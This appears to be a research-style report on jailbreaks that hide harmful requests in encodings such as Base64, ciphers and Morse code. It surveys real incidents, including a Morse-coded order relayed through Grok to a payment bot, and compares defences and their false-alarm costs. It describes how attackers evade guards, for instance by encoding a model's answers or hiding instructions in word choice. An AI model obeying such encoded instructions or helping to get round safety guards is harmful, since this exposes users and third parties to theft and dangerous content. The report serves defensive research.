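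Even if stronger models can read more encodings, attacks won't necessarily succeed more often. Suppose a weaker model decodes 40% of encoded requests and complies with half of those, so it gives unsafe answers to 20% of all requests. A stronger model that decodes 90% would give unsafe answers to 45% with the same safety training, but to 9% if better training cut compliance to one in ten decoded requests. The stronger model's unsafe answers would probably be more useful to an attacker, because stronger models lose less quality when jailbroken.

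Evidence from outside the study of encodings is also mixed. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models which produced better plans, articles and program code were also more likely to take harmful actions under attack. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026), a much larger comparison by a different group from the one that tested the invented script, reached a different result. It tested 32 open models with 3 billion to 235 billion weights, using five sets of harmful requests, two of which included 56 jailbreak techniques, and attacks that imitate the start of a model's reasoning. The three safest models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, all of which can reason at length before they answer.

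Li, Zhen and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and safety across the models they tested. Within most families, including Qwen and Llama, the larger models were less safe, as the capability argument predicts, but in Google's Gemma family they were safer. Differences between developers often outweighed these trends. Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024, was safer than Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, which came out between July and September 2025.

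The commercial models differed just as sharply. In one test, the researchers wrote the opening of a compliant reply and had each model continue it. On the AdvBench requests, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5% of the time, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro did so 76% of the time. None of the three had exceeded 2% on the plain requests. Not all commercial services handle a customer-written opening the same way, so the figures partly reflect how each service works as well as how its developer trained the model.

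Better reasoning doesn't guarantee safety either. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the output of its R1 model to improve their reasoning, and these were among the least safe in the comparison. The training weakened Llama-3.1-70B's existing refusals, raising its rate of unsafe answers from 7.9% to 58.6% in a test that added encouragement to the end of each request. Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that developers need to treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage of training.

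Their ranking is only indirect evidence about encodings, which account for just a few of the 56 techniques. Two of the three safest models had a weakness to encodings. Prompts that used Base64, sometimes combined with other techniques, made attacks on Qwen3-Next 4.4 times as successful. Two of the combined prompts made attacks on GPT-OSS-20B 4.1 times as successful. The starting rates were low, so the resulting rates may still be moderate. Even so, a model's overall safety score is a poor guide to how it handles a particular encoding.

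Under-generalisation requires capability, but the size of the failure also depends on which input forms the developer's safety training covers and how well refusals carry over to other forms.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of real attacks through encoded text in 2025 and 2026. The clearest case is a theft of about $200,000 in cryptocurrency, reported in May 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the attacker asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot, an automated system that can move funds between digital wallets. The decoded message was an order to transfer money from a wallet linked to Grok, and Bankrbot carried it out.

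*Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, includes an explanation from Bankrbot's developer. The system had once ignored commands in Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but its makers had not carried that protection over to the latest version. They restored it after the theft, and the developer said that 80% of the money had been returned.

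The theft caused a real loss, but it is weak evidence of under-generalisation. Translating Morse code is a harmless task, and the decisive error was Bankrbot's, which treated a public reply from Grok as an order from the wallet's owner. Attack of the Fanboy suggests that the Morse code got the order past filters that might have caught it in plain English. Neither report mentions anyone trying the same order in plain English, so Grok might have passed that on too.

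Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda named Base64 as one of four techniques that attackers frequently use to hide instructions for AI assistants in e-mails, along with invisible text, zero-width characters and comments in a message's underlying code. Barracuda did not give the scale of the campaign it analysed, and the article does not report how often an assistant decoded and followed a Base64 instruction.

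Larger searches of the web have mostly found simpler tricks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two investigations from April. Google used an archive of two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious planted instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found instructions aimed at financial fraud and data theft. Attackers usually hid ordinary text from human readers by making it tiny or nearly transparent, and neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, has also observed planted instructions on live websites, including a first attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

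These searches could easily have missed encoded instructions. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists the phrases that triggered its detection system. They are all in plain English, so an instruction in Base64 would not contain any of them.

Skilled testers use encodings. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' study came from people Anthropic invited to attack its safeguards or from expert testing organisations, and about two thirds of the 28 involved a cipher. However, none of the reports of real attacks describes a user who obtained dangerous help by encoding a request. Evidence of such attempts would mostly be in companies' private logs, so outsiders can't tell whether they are rare or just unreported.

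## Defences and what they cost

A defence against encoded attacks should stop harmful requests without blocking harmless ones that use the same encoding. Researchers usually measure a defence's success on encoded text, but most published false-alarm rates come from ordinary text. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* warns that these rates can't show how often a defence blocks harmless encoded requests.

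### Safety training on transformed examples

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse harmful requests put into unusual forms. This doesn't make the model more expensive to run, and in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Long and colleagues, it removed most unsafe answers to requests in the forms used in training.

Developers can't easily predict how far safety training on some input forms will carry over to others. Long and colleagues trained a model on seven language games, and it remained unsafe in an eighth. Tülu 3's later training stages improved its harm gap on encoded text, but not to the level it had on plaintext. Developers also need harmless examples in each form, or the model may learn to refuse every request written in that form.

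### The argument from unlimited encodings

Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, argue that a request has one meaning but endless possible wordings, and that safety has to deal with all of them. Applied to training, the argument runs like this:

1. A request can take far more forms than any training set can include.
2. Refusals learned in some forms don't reliably carry over to others.
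3. A capable model can read many of the forms that its safety training left out.
4. There will therefore always be some readable form in which the model is unsafe.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. A cipher that replaces each letter with another can choose among 26 symbols for A, 25 for B and so on, which gives 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers. A training set with a billion examples, each in a different cipher, would include about one in every 4 × 10¹⁷. Models limit prompt length, so the number of forms is finite, but that makes no practical difference.

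The third premise has limits, because complicated forms soon become unreadable. *AI Security Leaderboard* applied at most one transformation to each prompt because chained transformations tended to produce text that models could not parse.

The second premise is the weakest, because counting the ciphers can't establish it. If a model learned the right rule, refusal might generalise to ciphers it had never seen, as a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add new numbers. So far the experiments show only partial and erratic generalisation. Broomfield and colleagues suggest training models to represent inputs more similarly when they have the same meaning, whatever their form. If that worked, the premise would no longer hold, but they leave the idea to future research.

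A defence can also work without a list of encodings if it checks what a request means once decoded, or checks the answer.

### Rewriting the request in plain language

Ordinary software can decode a known encoding. Nguyen and colleagues propose a two-stage defence that first converts unusual input into plain language and then passes the result to an existing detector of harmful prompts. They would decode Base64 directly, use text-recognition software to read ASCII art, and use a separate language model to reassemble requests that arrive in pieces. They have not yet built or tested the defence.

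Even the Base64 step is harder than it looks, because the software has to find the encoded part first. The proverb from the beginning, TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu, is easy to spot and decode. But the ordinary word "make" is also valid Base64. It decodes to the numbers 153, 169 and 30, which don't spell anything. A filter therefore has to decode each possible string and check whether the result is readable. Many genuine Base64 strings contain images or other files, so there may be no text to check.

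Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder written for one encoding can be very accurate but is useless against others, while a learned detector covers more encodings but is less accurate.

Broomfield and colleagues use a language model as a general-purpose rewriter. Their Structure Rewriting Guardrail works in four steps:

1. A model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction without answering it.
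2. The main model responds to the rewritten instruction.
3. If the main model refuses, the user receives that refusal.
4. If it doesn't refuse, the main model answers the original input.

This approach relies on the model's existing ability to refuse plain English requests, so the model needs no retraining for each new form. The researchers tested the approach on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image-based prompt that had worked best against that model, both of which split the request across several pictures of words. They compared the approach with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia.

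| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

This test measured false alarms on harmless requests in the same unusual forms as the attacks, which most tests of defences do not do. The harmless set contained 90 everyday requests in each of the two forms. GPT-4o refused 13% of them without any guardrail, so the model itself probably accounts for most of the 17%. The rise from 13% to 17% is about seven replies and could be chance, but the gap between 17% and NeMo's 42% is much too large for that.

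The test covered only pictures, so it doesn't show how well rewriting works on text ciphers or translations. With rewriting, a harmless request takes three runs of a large model instead of one, plus a check for refusal. If the rewriter misreads a harmful request as harmless, the main model receives the original with no further protection. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, and used GPT-4o for both.

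### Reasoning before answering

A model can also translate an encoded request itself. Goldstein and colleagues propose forcing it to decode every encoded message in writing, even when the user tells it not to. Models that reason at length before they answer may do this without being forced. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, trains such models to recall the safety rules relevant to a request and reason about them before replying.

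Unsafe answers fell sharply when Li and colleagues' models restated each request in English before answering, as the timing account of refusal predicts. This is the clearest evidence that writing out the plaintext helps.

Results for commercial reasoning models are suggestive but inconclusive. In Nguyen and colleagues' small Base64 test, the reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, but the two models differ in many other ways. *AI Security Leaderboard* states that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to notice an attack and a monitor has more text to check. It doesn't quantify this effect, and its attacks use many techniques besides encodings.

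Reasoning doesn't help if the model has not learned to use it for safety. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B became much less safe after training on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Generating the reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive. None of these results shows whether reasoning makes models refuse harmless encoded requests more or less often, although a model that decodes a message before judging it should have less reason to refuse it for looking odd.

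### Guard models on the request and the answer

A guard model can check the answer even when it can't decode the request. If a user asks a dangerous question in an obscure cipher and the model replies in plain English, the guard can block the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, early 2025) describes Anthropic's system, in which one guard screens requests and another screens answers. To train the guards, the researchers had a language model generate example requests and answers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, so this is also training on transformed examples, but for the guards instead of the main model. The answer guard updates its score with every token and can cut off an answer partway through.

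The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all requests in a subject area. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, that version refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without guards. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The test included attacks that the guards had not been trained on, but the overall result combines encodings with other attacks.

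The obvious way round an output guard is to have the model encode its answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers did this to the earlier system. Private code words are harder to handle than Base64, which a guard can decode without seeing the request. If two friends agree that "the parcel" means a surprise party, someone who reads the reply "The parcel arrives on Friday" will miss its meaning unless they also saw the agreement.

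Anthropic's newer guard therefore reads the request and answer together. It was more robust than the earlier pair of guards but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the researchers first added a lightweight guard that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full one. They then replaced the lightweight guard with a probe that reads the main model's activations. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no compute.

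| System | Computing cost of the guards (earlier pair = 100) | Serious flaws found / attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of guards | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard, then expensive guard | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive guard | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

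A serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system clearly costs less to run, but whether it is more robust is less certain because there are so few serious flaws to compare. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 flaws on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. However, testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

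Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with Sharma and colleagues' 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. Some of the refused messages must have been harmful, so the share of harmless traffic blocked is lower than 0.05%. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second guard, so fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges ended in a refusal.

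These averages don't show how often the guards block harmless encoded text, which makes up a small part of ordinary traffic. The guards in these tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so an encoded request for help with fraud would be outside their scope. Determined attackers can still get past the guards if they accept weaker answers. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Some of the complex ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested also got past Anthropic's guard more than half the time.

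Other companies' protection varies greatly. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 assembled by an expert. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as biology or cyber attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert combinations |
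|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Encodings were among the 17 transformations in the toolkit, but FAR.AI reports no separate result for them. Its test questions were all harmful, so a model could do well by refusing everything. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the test as a floor and not a certificate of security. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a more persistent attacker would adapt to each model's replies. Still, two companies' defences withstood combinations that worked hundreds of times on competitors' models. FAR.AI says developers can close these gaps with methods that others have already publicly described and deployed.

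### How capable a guard has to be

A guard that is weaker than the model it protects may miss content that the model can read. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used the term "safety–capability parity" for the aim of making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Broomfield and colleagues' advice about choosing a rewriter follows the same principle, and Goldstein and colleagues also want guards to become more capable as the models do.

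Full parity with the main model would require a guard of the same size, which could roughly double the compute needed for each answer. A guard that powerful would also need safety training of its own.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no guard that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open.

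The standard puzzle is based on repeated squaring. A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and replacing 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, gives the same answer. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When the divisor is hundreds of digits long, the person who chose its factors can still use this shortcut, but no one else has a known way to skip the squarings.

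In the proof, an attacker hides a puzzle in the choice of words in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction inside. A much faster guard can't solve it in time, and can't even tell that the prompt contains one. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
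- The guard runs much faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- The guard's designers can send the model prompts and observe its answers, but can't use its weights or activations.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct specially to find and solve such puzzles.

Further theorems change these conditions. In the table, a method is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

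| What the guard does | Extra condition | Guards that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | The model shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient ones |
| Screens prompts | The model has a public key, which the guard also knows | All efficient ones |
| Screens answers | Nobody has direct access to the standard that determines which answers are harmful | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model |
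| Rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the edits the guard may make | Efficient ones limited to those edits |

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety. Their theorems support this, but don't show that filters fail against the encodings people actually use. Existing models aren't built to solve puzzles hidden in word choice. Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum network.

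Base64 is at the other extreme. Any computer can decode it almost instantly, so a guard can be far less capable than the model and still undo it. An invented cipher falls in between, because a small guard may be unable to work it out from the prompt.

The proofs also don't rule out two of the defences already in use. Ball and colleagues point out that screening answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem about answers concerns cases such as a business plan whose damage only becomes apparent later. It doesn't cover a plain-English recipe for a poison. The proofs assume that the guard can't see inside the model, so they don't cover a probe that reads the model's activations.

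A probe still doesn't automatically match the model's ability to interpret encoded requests, because it can use the information the model extracts only if it detects the signal. Li and colleagues' English-trained probes detected it less reliably in the invented script than in English. Probes may therefore need training on encoded examples too, which again raises the question of how well such training generalises.

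### Refusing unreadable text outright

The easiest defence is to reject any input in a form that the guard can't read. This stops every attack that the guard recognises as encoded, however the encoding works, and it needs no decoder. A developer can also use a narrower rule. Sharma and colleagues trained their input guard to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible when read on its own, which should affect fewer people than a ban on encodings.

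Refusing every prompt in an unusual encoding also blocks harmless users. Llama-3.1-8B in effect does this with lookalike letters, refusing nearly all prompts written in them, though nobody intended it. This does little harm because few people write in lookalike letters, but a ban on Base64 would stop a programmer from asking why an e-mail attachment won't open.

The definition of "unreadable" matters just as much. If it means whatever a small guard model trained mainly on English can't interpret, it will include many natural languages. Nguyen and colleagues note that existing detectors struggle with harmless input that isn't ordinary prose, such as code or strings of symbols.

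### A worked example of false alarms

A low overall rate of blocked harmless messages can hide a high rate for some kinds of message. Suppose a chat service receives ten million harmless messages a day. The figures in this table are made up, except those calculated from the others. The last column gives the chance that someone who sends 20 messages of that kind in a day has at least one blocked, assuming each message has the same independent chance of being blocked.

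| Kind of message | Messages per day | False-alarm rate | Blocked per day | Chance of a block in 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose in major languages | 8,900,000 | 0.02% | 1,780 | 0.4% |
| Program code | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Minority languages | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 18% |
| Base64 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 88% |
| All messages | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 4,680 | |

The service could truthfully report an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05%, even though Base64 messages make up a thousandth of the traffic and more than a fifth of the false alarms. A programmer who regularly uses Base64 would have a message wrongly blocked nearly every day, and someone who writes in a minority language would have one blocked about every five or six days.

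If attackers add ten harmful Base64 messages a day and the guard catches nine, it blocks 1,009 Base64 messages a day, fewer than 1% of which are attacks. A ban on Base64 would also catch the tenth attack, but it would block 9,000 more messages from honest users. That might be justified if the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, but hardly if they want an insulting poem.

A developer can find such differences only by testing harmless messages of each kind separately, and small tests aren't enough. If a guard blocks none of 90 harmless messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless messages of that kind with no false alarms.
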